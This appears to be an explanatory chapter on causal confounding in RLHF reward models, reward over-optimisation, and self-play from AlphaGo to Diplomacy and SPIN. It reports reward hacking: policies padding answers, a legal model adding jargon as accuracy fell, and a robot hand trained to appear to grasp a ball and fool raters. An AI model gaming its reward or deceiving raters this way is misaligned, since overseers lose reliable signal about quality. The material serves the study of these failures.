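Suppose a developer collects answers from many writers. Half know the subject and write informative answers, and half don't. Knowledgeable writers have more to say, so 80% of their answers are long, compared with 20% of the others' answers. When raters compare two answers, they ignore length and choose the informative one, or toss a coin if both or neither are informative.

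Suppose a long answer is informative with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2. When the two are paired, only the long answer is informative in 64% of cases, and they are tied in 32%. Raters who prefer informative answers and split ties evenly will therefore choose the long answer 64 + 16 = 80% of the time. A reward model that can measure length but cannot recognise informative content will fit that figure by scoring long answers log 4 ≈ 1.39 points above short ones under the Bradley–Terry rule.

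The writer's knowledge is a confounder because it affects both how long an answer is and whether it wins. If the developer had assigned lengths at random, long answers would have won half the time.

The developer now trains a language model on this score. The model starts with the writers' habits and knows the subject in half of its prompts, and the training teaches it no new facts. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a long answer by 4 when β is 1 and by 16 when β is 0.5.

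| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, subject known | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Long answers, subject unknown | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Average score (short answer = 0) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Informative answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score keeps rising while the answers only get longer.

A reward model that could detect informative content would not reward length, because when two answers are equally informative, raters prefer the longer one half the time. Real reward models fall somewhere in between. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533, and the best correction tested lowered this only to 0.468. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training a policy, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO against a reward model doubled its average answer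 length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that took length into account when rescaling rewards raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens. Its gains matched or exceeded those of standard GRPO, so the extra thousand tokens had contributed little.

### What the comparisons leave out

When a reward model credits length in this way, it rewards a feature that only accompanies the one raters value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) call this causal misidentification in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*.

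A single reward score can hide differences between raters. Suppose experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 90% of the time, beginners do so 10% of the time, and 70% of the raters are beginners. The technical answer then wins 34% of all comparisons, and a single score puts it 0.66 points below the plain one. The true gap is 2.2 points in favour of the technical answer for experts and 2.2 points against it for beginners. A policy that follows the single score will give experts plain answers, and more consistently the harder it optimises.

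Their third problem is confounding by facts about the user, such as the user's goal. A developer might hire testers who try to provoke a model and reward it for refusing, while ordinary users ask for help. Say testers write 90% of the prompts about household chemicals and prefer a refusal 95% of the time, while ordinary users prefer one 10% of the time. Refusals then win 86.5% of these comparisons. If only 5% of people who ask about chemicals after release resemble the testers, about 14% of those asking would prefer a refusal. The user's purpose influenced both the prompt and the judgement, but the reward model's input included the prompt and not the purpose. The score would have been right on average if the same mixture of people had used the released model.

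Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use assumptions from causal inference to explain when a learned reward holds for new prompts and answers. Nothing unrecorded may influence both what a rater sees and how the rater judges it. The comparisons must cover the combinations of features that the policy might produce, including long answers that say little. The reward model must also be able to recognise the features that matter. Ordinary preference data may not meet the first two requirements, because users choose their own prompts and a model's samples show only what it already tends to write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore call for targeted interventions in data collection. For example, a developer could pad an answer without adding information and ask raters to compare the two versions.

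More data of the same kind would not be a substitute. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) separate two questions that developers often confuse: whether the data could reveal an effect at all, and how precisely a finite sample estimates it. Their example is an automated judge biased towards long answers, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. Judging more answers gives a more precise estimate of the biased score but no information about the bias. They add that raters may never see some kinds of answer, and that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can represent. Their paper is mostly a research agenda, but they also warn that putting causal methods into a training objective does not produce causal understanding unless the methods' assumptions hold.

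### Learning from randomised readers

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) considers datasets that pair each text with a number, such as a rating. If readers choose their own texts, the ratings are misleading. For example, people who enjoy hate speech are more likely to read it and to rate it highly, so a model trained on those ratings learns that readers like it. Crowdsourcing platforms avoid this by assigning texts to readers at random, which makes the dataset a randomised experiment.

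The first method that Lin and colleagues propose, causal preference optimisation, reweights the ratings to estimate how a different writer would do:

value of model f = average of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] · y

Here y is the rating of text x, P_R(x) is the probability that the experiment showed x, and P_f(x) is the probability that the model writes x. Suppose an experiment shows texts A and B equally often, and their average ratings are 0.6 and 0.2. If the model writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, A's ratings get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B's get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is ½ · 1.8 · 0.6 + ½ · 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.56, which is the average rating the model's texts would receive.

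Their second method adds a model that predicts ratings, which can learn from large amounts of non-randomised data, and uses the experiment to correct its errors. Suppose the predictor has the two ratings swapped, with 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. The predictions alone give the model a value of 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.24. The reweighted prediction errors from the experiment come to ½ · 1.8 · 0.4 − ½ · 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.32, and adding them to 0.24 again gives 0.56. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the predictor or the experiment's probabilities are right.

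Lin and colleagues point out that standard RLHF corresponds to using the predictor alone. They compared this approach with the doubly robust method on ratings of texts about the Hong Kong protests, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When they reversed the sign of every rating in the predictor's training data, the RLHF-style method got significantly worse, but the doubly robust method, which still had the randomised ratings, did not. The test confirms that a modest randomised dataset can protect against a very bad reward model. However, reversing every rating is a much cruder fault than real confounding, and GPT-4 did the judging on a task where people agreed with one another only slightly. Lin and colleagues leave the further derivation needed for pairwise preference data to later work.

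### Learning from historical records

Companies usually have far more observational than experimental data. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, shows how such data can mislead, using answers from Academia Stack Exchange. Answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, built preference pairs from the scores and trained models on them. After supervised training, 13.7% of generated answers contained "Happy", close to the one day in seven that is a Monday. After DPO the figure was 21.2%, although the phrase had not affected any reader's vote, since Loghmani added it afterwards.

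Historical records still contain useful information. The news site Upworthy ran controlled tests of alternative headlines, and Loghmani simulated a company that runs no experiments by keeping only one headline and its click rate from each test. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on these records scored 0.74 at picking the winning headline, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the experiments scored 0.82. Part of the gap may be due to the amount of data, since the records contained only about 26% of the headlines.

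A developer would have trouble noticing the problem from the records alone. Click rates varied by month, and held-out records had the same monthly pattern. The setting that looked best on held-out records therefore restrained the model too little, and the setting that did best in real experiments was nearly three times as strict.

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates the confounder's contribution to each outcome and subtracts it before training. In a simulation with sports headlines, a headline's performance was its positive sentiment plus 0.1 times the popularity of its topic, plus noise. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 for each added unit of sentiment, because sad news attracts more interest. Performance therefore changed by 1 − 1.05 = −0.05 per unit of sentiment, so cheerful headlines look slightly harmful in the data although they help.

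| Reward used in training | Sentiment, popularity independent | Sentiment, popularity tied to sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Recorded performance | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Recorded performance, popularity given as text | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment | 0.917 | 0.917 |

Training on recorded performance also raised the number of headlines that mentioned the popular East Coast teams from 613 to about 1,190 out of 3,000. Giving the reward model the topic's popularity as an input did not help in the harder case. DeconfoundLM used an instrumental variable, which shifts the confounder and affects the outcome only through it. This method requires knowing what the confounder is, recording it and finding a valid instrument. In the length example, the confounder is the writer's knowledge, and a developer would not have identified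 it, recorded it or found an instrument for it.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning as Debiasing*, apply causal reasoning to the policy step. They observe that pretraining data can link harmless phrases to toxic ones, so that a prompt expressing certainty ("99 percent sure") leads to an insult. Their method compares the rewards of the model's current and original answers to each prompt, and the update gives more weight to prompts where the two rewards differ most. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the main toxicity measure was 0.083 after ordinary PPO and 0.049 after their method. Two other measures fell by less, from 0.175 to 0.145 and from 0.078 to 0.057.

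Xia and colleagues state that the reward model must not share the biases of the training data. In the length example, which violates this condition, the reward changes most on the prompts where the policy has lengthened its answers, so the paper's weighting would push the policy harder toward long answers.

### Over-optimisation

A flawed reward can improve a model for a while and then damage it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

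| β | Share of the third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, which is better on both measures. Under stronger optimisation, most of the probability moves to the third answer, and quality collapses while the reward keeps rising. Checking the reward model on samples from the starting model would hardly reveal the problem, because the third answer appears in only one of every fifty samples.

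The standard measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans and called its score the gold reward. Its choices between pairs of answers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and watched the gold reward. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

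R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. Beyond it, further training makes the gold reward fall although the proxy reward goes on climbing. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and hence a later and higher peak, while a hardly changed. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

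"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" distinguishes several ways in which optimising a proxy reward can fail. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, some of the optimisation goes into selecting lucky noise. When the two have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real, and the gold reward never falls. Gao et al. expect a feature like length, which shares a cause with quality, to behave in much the same way, with some optimisation going into length without improving quality. They attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to the policy reaching answers unlike any the proxy learned from. On this account, confounding in the reward model explains why the gains fall short of the proxy score, and a lack of coverage explains why they reverse. The same feature can be involved in both problems, since length may be a good sign of quality among the original answers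 but a poor one among answers three times as long.

Optimising an imperfect reward does not always make a policy worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every answer's true score. Every score is then wrong, but the answers are still ranked correctly. Whether optimisation does harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour it selects.

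The same pattern appears in current systems and methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and its relatives, which have no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions with rubric scores improved on a separate, harder medical benchmark until about step 240, when it reached 31.2%. By step 600 it had declined on that benchmark, while its training-style score rose to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, a net loss of 43 percentage points in accuracy. The proxy reward kept climbing as the answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon.

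### How much more data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. In their model the best achievable gain over the starting policy is roughly

gain ≈ σ √(2 · min{K, log M})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The reasoning is short. M comparisons tell the policy about at most 2M answers, so it can do no better than pick the best of those, and the expected best of n random draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 log n). The divergence sets a similar limit, because picking the best of N samples costs a divergence of about log N. A developer should therefore let K grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

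They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. If the bare formula held exactly and data were the limit, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%.

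The result is also optimistic because the label noise was random. The pattern survived in tests where noise reversed about a third of the labels, since random errors average out, but a bias shared among human raters would not. The gold model defines what is good in this experiment, as in that of Gao and colleagues, so neither can measure a difference between what raters choose and what they would want on reflection. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

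### Fresh comparisons

Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, rather than keep a fixed set of judgements. In the length example, this completely removes the credit for length. The model draws on the same knowledge for two answers to the same prompt, so either both are informative or both are uninformative, and the raters choose at random. Longer answers therefore win half the time. Sampling has the same effect as random assignment here, because chance decides which of the two answers is longer.

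The old comparisons have to be removed, because in an even mixture of old and new pairs, long answers still win 65% of the time and still get a credit of 0.62 points.

Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of repetition. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward rises by b · d · log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The term with a, which reflects the share of optimisation lost to noise, does not change. The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant across stages, which they did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) reports that reward-model problems persist even under repeated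 RLHF.

One reason may be the raters' own biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people systematically favour longer answers and answers that agree with their beliefs. Length or agreement is then a real cause of these raters' choices. Collecting new comparisons will give an accurate estimate of its effect, and the policy will learn to exploit it.

Removing the unwanted feature by hand causes its own problems. Two length corrections discussed in *Reward Bias Substitution* made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to want the longer answer. Correcting one bias can also shift the optimisation to another. In the DPO experiments, a length correction did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

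Checkable rewards replace the rater's judgement with a test of the answer, so length and tone earn no reward unless they help to produce a correct answer. This solves the problem for mathematics and much of programming, to the extent that the test measures what the developer wants. The legal model's questions had known answers, so a reward for accuracy would have penalised what its proxy encouraged. Most medical advice questions have no known answer to check against, and the rubrics used instead can also be over-optimised.

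For those tasks, the feedback doesn't include what happened after somebody used the answer. Gao and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Raters fooled by the trick could not have discovered it by comparing more of the same videos, but a sensor in the hand would have exposed it. Randomised tests with readers are closer to such a sensor than comparisons are, but they have to record the right outcome, and Upworthy's tests recorded clicks.

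## Self-play in games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program can apply this rule to score its own games without human raters or a reward model. It still needs an opponent, and in self-play that opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the program.

In the basic self-play loop, the current network plays a game against a copy of itself. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1. The trainer makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely, then replaces the opponent with the updated network and repeats the loop. The update also discourages any good moves the loser made, but over many games good moves appear more often on the winning side.

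A learner that plays a fixed opponent loses every game if the opponent is far stronger, and wins every game once it outgrows a weak one. In both cases the rewards are all the same, so the learner can't tell its better moves from its worse ones. A learner that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games, so the results vary as much as they can. The copy improves with the learner, so the difficulty rises without anybody having to set it.

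### AlphaGo began as a predictor

DeepMind trained AlphaGo to predict human moves before training it to win. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network correctly predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

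They then copied the network's weights and trained the copy by self-play, using the policy gradient with the game's result as the reward. In each game the opponent was a randomly chosen earlier version, which kept the network from adapting too narrowly to its latest version. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the predictor it was copied from. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. An earlier network trained only to predict human moves won 11% against Pachi.

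AlphaGo chooses its moves with a tree search, which plays out possible continuations from a shortlist of promising moves. The search worked better when the shortlist came from the predictor than when it came from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players spread their choices over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on the single best one. But for judging who was ahead, a network trained on the self-play network's games worked better than one based on the predictor's. The complete program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

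### AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started from random weights and was given only the rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues put the search inside the training loop. For each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations, using the network to propose which moves to explore and to estimate who is winning in the positions they lead to. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but the search finds that B leads to better positions and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then moves the network's probability for B towards 75%. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

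The loss that the trainer minimises is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the result of the game (1 or −1), v is the network's forecast of it, p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a, and π(a) is the weight the search gave to that move. The middle term is the same log-loss used in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero's network is therefore still a predictor, but it predicts the moves and results of a much stronger player, the same network aided by the search.

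In each round, the best version so far plays 25,000 games against itself, and training uses positions sampled from the most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best version and replaces it only if it wins more than 55%. A new network that was only as strong as the best version would pass this test about one time in fifty. A player who wins 55% of games is about 35 points above the opponent on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A hundred replacements would therefore add about 3,500 points if each gain held against all opponents, not only against the previous version.

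In Go, the gains from self-play accumulated. After three days of training, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in a large collection of human games. They tested both networks on professional games.

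| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Match between the two players | Lost | Won, within 24 hours of training |

The network that was better at predicting what professionals would do was worse at playing Go. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% of the professional moves, still fewer than the human-trained one. The second row shows that self-play also gave the better forecast of who would win. (The running text of the paper states the opposite, but its table of errors gives these figures.)

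The comparison is limited because the human games came from amateurs, which restricts how strong a predictor trained on them can be. AlphaGo Master is a harder test. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with training on human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human play, but it does show that human games weren't necessary to reach that level.

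### Nothing on the board is hidden

Go has little confounding because both players see the whole board. Schulte and Poupart therefore consider even the human games that AlphaGo first learned from to be safe data for estimating the effects of moves.

The records omit how good the players were. Suppose a sharp move wins 90% of games when a strong player makes it and 30% when a weak player does. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of strong and weak players, and that strong players choose the move nine times as often. Then, in the records, the move wins 84% of the time. A weak program that copied the move would win only 30% of the time, because it could not follow it up. This is the same predictor-policy incoherence as in the card game. Self-play removes it because the network that makes the move also plays the rest of the game.

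### Planning models that omit what the player saw

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the exact rules to work out the position after each move. DeepMind's later program MuZero plans with a learned model instead. The model predicts the results of a proposed sequence of actions from the current situation, but not what the player would see along the way. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) calls this a partial model and shows that it can be wrong about the effects of actions, however much data it has.

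*Planning from Pixels using Inverse Dynamics Models* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2020) illustrates the fault with Simon Says, in which players must obey only the orders that begin with "Simon says". Suppose a game has ten orders, each with an even chance of being genuine, and a skilled player wins every time. A model trained on this player's games to predict a win from the sequence of actions alone (obey, stand still, obey and so on) gives every sequence a win probability of 1, because every sequence in its data ended in a win. But a player who followed a sequence chosen in advance would win only one game in 1,024 on average. The orders are a confounder because they influenced both the skilled player's actions and the result, and the model never received them.

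These games can come from the agent's own play. Learning from its own experience protects an agent from confounding only if the learner keeps everything the policy saw. A partial model discards some of that information, which has the same effect as deleting the search results from an assistant's transcripts before training on them.

Rezende and colleagues show how the fault leads to a bad decision. An agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. Suppose the agent learns to hug 95% of the teddy bears and 5% of the grizzlies. In its records, 95% of hugs went to teddy bears, so a model given only "visit, hug" predicts a reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93. But the expected reward for visiting the forest and hugging any bear is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.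 If the reward for staying at home is 0.6, a planner using this model will choose the forest, where even the best policy averages only 0.5.

One remedy is to collect the data with a policy that ignores what it sees. Paster and colleagues had their agent fix a plan at the start and follow it, apart from occasional random actions. They found that this made a negligible difference in their tasks, though they accept that it could hurt training in more random environments. Rezende and colleagues object that such a policy needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations in a complex environment.

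Their own remedy gives the model a variable that lies between what the agent saw and what it did, such as the action the agent intended before any random exploration. Suppose the agent in the forest always intends to hug a teddy bear and run from a grizzly, but sometimes does the opposite at random. In the records, hugging then earns 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run. Each intention occurs half the time, so the model can average the two and get the right answer, 0.25, without predicting what a bear looks like.

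Even a correct value for a fixed sequence of actions can mislead a planner. Suppose staying at home earned 0.4. A planner that fixed its actions in advance would value the forest at 0.25 and stay at home, although an agent that looks at the bear before deciding earns 0.5 there. Rezende and colleagues therefore have the planner evaluate a policy, which chooses actions based on observations, instead of a fixed sequence.

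The fault arises only in games with chance or hidden information. In Go, the current board and both players' moves determine every later board, so leaving out the boards in between loses no information. A model that leaves them out can therefore plan well in Go but badly in a game with dice.

### Cycles and averages

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. If the game is balanced, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The player doesn't need to know how the opponent thinks, which is why programs that have never played against a human can beat human champions.

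Repeatedly training a policy against its latest version does not always make it stronger overall. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a player who always plays rock is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock. Each version beats the previous one every time, but the fourth is the same as the first.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the failure to self-play's assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This is often false in games where players move at the same time or hide information, such as poker or the video game StarCraft. Go has no hidden information, so every position has a best move against perfect play, and a player never needs to be unpredictable.

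In 1951 George Brown proposed a remedy, fictitious play, in which each player replies to the opponent's average behaviour so far and not to the latest move. Starting from rock, and switching to the new move whenever two replies are equally good, the sequence runs

rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors

After these 15 rounds the counts are 4, 5 and 6, and after 105 rounds they are 34, 35 and 36. The individual moves keep cycling, but their average approaches the equilibrium, which plays each move a third of the time. An opponent who knew the average could win only 1/15 of a point per game after 15 rounds and 1/105 after 105.

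The naive cycle also plays each move a third of the time, so its average is correct here, but only because every win is worth the same. If a win with rock is worth 3 points and other wins are worth 1, the equilibrium plays paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. The naive cycle still plays each move a third of the time, and an opponent who always plays rock averages 2/3 of a point per game against that mix. Fictitious play converges to the equilibrium in this game too, as it does in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

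A neural network cannot easily store an average over all its past versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) solves this with two networks. One learns the best reply by reinforcement learning, and the other learns by supervised prediction to imitate the first network's play over time. The imitating network approaches the equilibrium. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, the method came close to an equilibrium while common reinforcement-learning methods diverged. But the method is slow. In *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019), it took more than 3,000 rounds to converge in matching pennies, a two-choice guessing game, where plain fictitious play took 200.

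### Partners instead of opponents

The guarantee disappears when players share a goal. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which a program moves first and a person second. In both, the program assumes the person will reply perfectly. In the competitive game, it takes the branch that secures it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person blunders. In the cooperative game, where both want the highest shared score, it takes the branch that leads to 8 points, but if the person blunders, both get 1, the worst result available.

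Games with shared rewards can also have several equilibria. Two people who meet in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Self-play will settle on one of these at random. Two programs from separate training runs would then collide half the time, although each passes its own copy perfectly. In a zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, because every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum expected score.

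Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and serve it, and both earn 20 points for each soup. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and used behaviour cloning to build two models of human play from separate halves of the records. They kept one model for training and used the other in place of a person in tests. They compared an agent trained by self-play, one trained in a population of other agents, and one trained by reinforcement learning with the first model as its partner.

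The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the human stand-in. The cloned model, which had only learned to predict people, was often a better partner than they were, although in Go the self-play player beat the predictor. The agent trained alongside the human model did best of the three.

Sixty people then played with the agents, each person with one type. The agent trained with the human model clearly outscored the other two types in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the other two kitchens. Its advantage was smaller than with the stand-in, probably because real people adapted to the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in couldn't do. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, it would move round the kitchen in only one direction and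 kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

Each of these agents acted as if its partner were another copy of itself. On-policy training had correctly estimated what its actions achieved with that partner, but people were a different environment. Carroll and colleagues consider another explanation, that training with the human model helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations. They think this unlikely, because population training should then have helped too and did not, but they do not rule it out. Testing agents with stand-ins for people is also imperfect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models cloned from the same human records did not cover the full range of the people's behavior.

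Later methods train an agent with many different partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one of these, fictitious co-play. Its partners are several self-play agents and saved versions of them from different points in training, so they vary in both habits and skill. Researchers still use the original five kitchens for this work, including in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026).

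### Self-play held close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres. They all move at once, and nobody gets far without support from others. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied the version without messages, where players can signal their intentions only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, which learned from scratch by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. The problem would be worse with free conversation, and it matters for self-play on text, because a self-play agent that had never seen human language would almost certainly not develop English.

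Their solution penalises each player for moving away from a model that imitates human play:

value to player i = expected score − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy and τᵢ is the imitation model. This is the KL-penalised objective of RLHF with λ in place of β, and its solution has the same form, with each move's probability proportional to τᵢ · exp(expected score/λ). Unlike in RLHF, the expected score depends on what the other players do, and their objectives have their own penalties.

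Suppose the imitation model plays move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and B raises the expected score by 0.01. A player with λ at 0.1 chooses B 22% of the time, one with λ at 0.01 chooses it 40% of the time, and one with λ at 0.0001 always chooses it. When the agent, Diplodocus, plans a move, it models the players as having a mixture of λ values, which produce play ranging from nearly human to nearly optimal. It then normally chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001, which gives close to the best response to the human-like play it predicts from the others.

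Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. They also tested the agents against a population of other programs. A player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so equal players would get 14.3% each.

| Agent | Training | Score against programs | Score against people |
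|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with penalty | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range of penalties, some very weak | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Best reply to a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human-like start, no penalty | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

By Elo rating, Diplodocus-High came first among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd. Each agent's score has a wide margin of error, about four percentage points either way. Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or that the tournament alone shows a difference in strength between Diplodocus and BRBot. The gap between those two agents was much wider in games against other programs. They suggest that BRBot learned to exploit blunders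 that the imitation model makes and people rarely make, much as a policy can exploit the errors of a fixed reward model.

Like Diplodocus, DNVI started from a policy trained to imitate humans, but its self-play training did not keep it close to that policy. As self-play continued, it became worse at predicting human moves, and it scored far below Diplodocus against human-like opponents. Diplodocus-High improved its score during training while continuing to predict human moves well.

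## Self-play with language models

Self-play on text needs a second player and a way to decide which player did better. The second player can be another copy of the model, but the score is harder to obtain because a conversation doesn't end in a win or loss as a board game does. Current methods take the score from a fixed set of example answers, a model of human preferences, a check against a known answer, or the rules of a game. The source of the score limits what the model can learn, and much of the human input enters through it.

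### Playing against a set of example answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) proposed SPIN, a method that starts from an instruction-tuned model. The model writes its own answers to prompts from the tuning dataset. The trainer pairs each answer with the dataset's answer to the same prompt and applies the DPO loss, always treating the dataset's answer as the preferred one. The updated model then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

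If the model can represent any distribution and each round of training is exact, a round gives

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · [p_data(y) / p_old(y)]^(1/λ)

where λ plays the part of β in DPO. Suppose the dataset answers a certain question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the model starts at 50% each. With λ at 2, the model gives A 67% of the time after one round, 74% after two and 77% after three. At 80%, the winners and losers come from the same distribution and the training signal disappears. If A is simply the correct answer, the best policy gives it every time, but SPIN stops at 80%.

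SPIN therefore has the same optimum as supervised training on the dataset, so it refines imitation without adding a new goal. A model that reached this optimum would perfectly predict the dataset's authors, so it could still fall into self-delusion.

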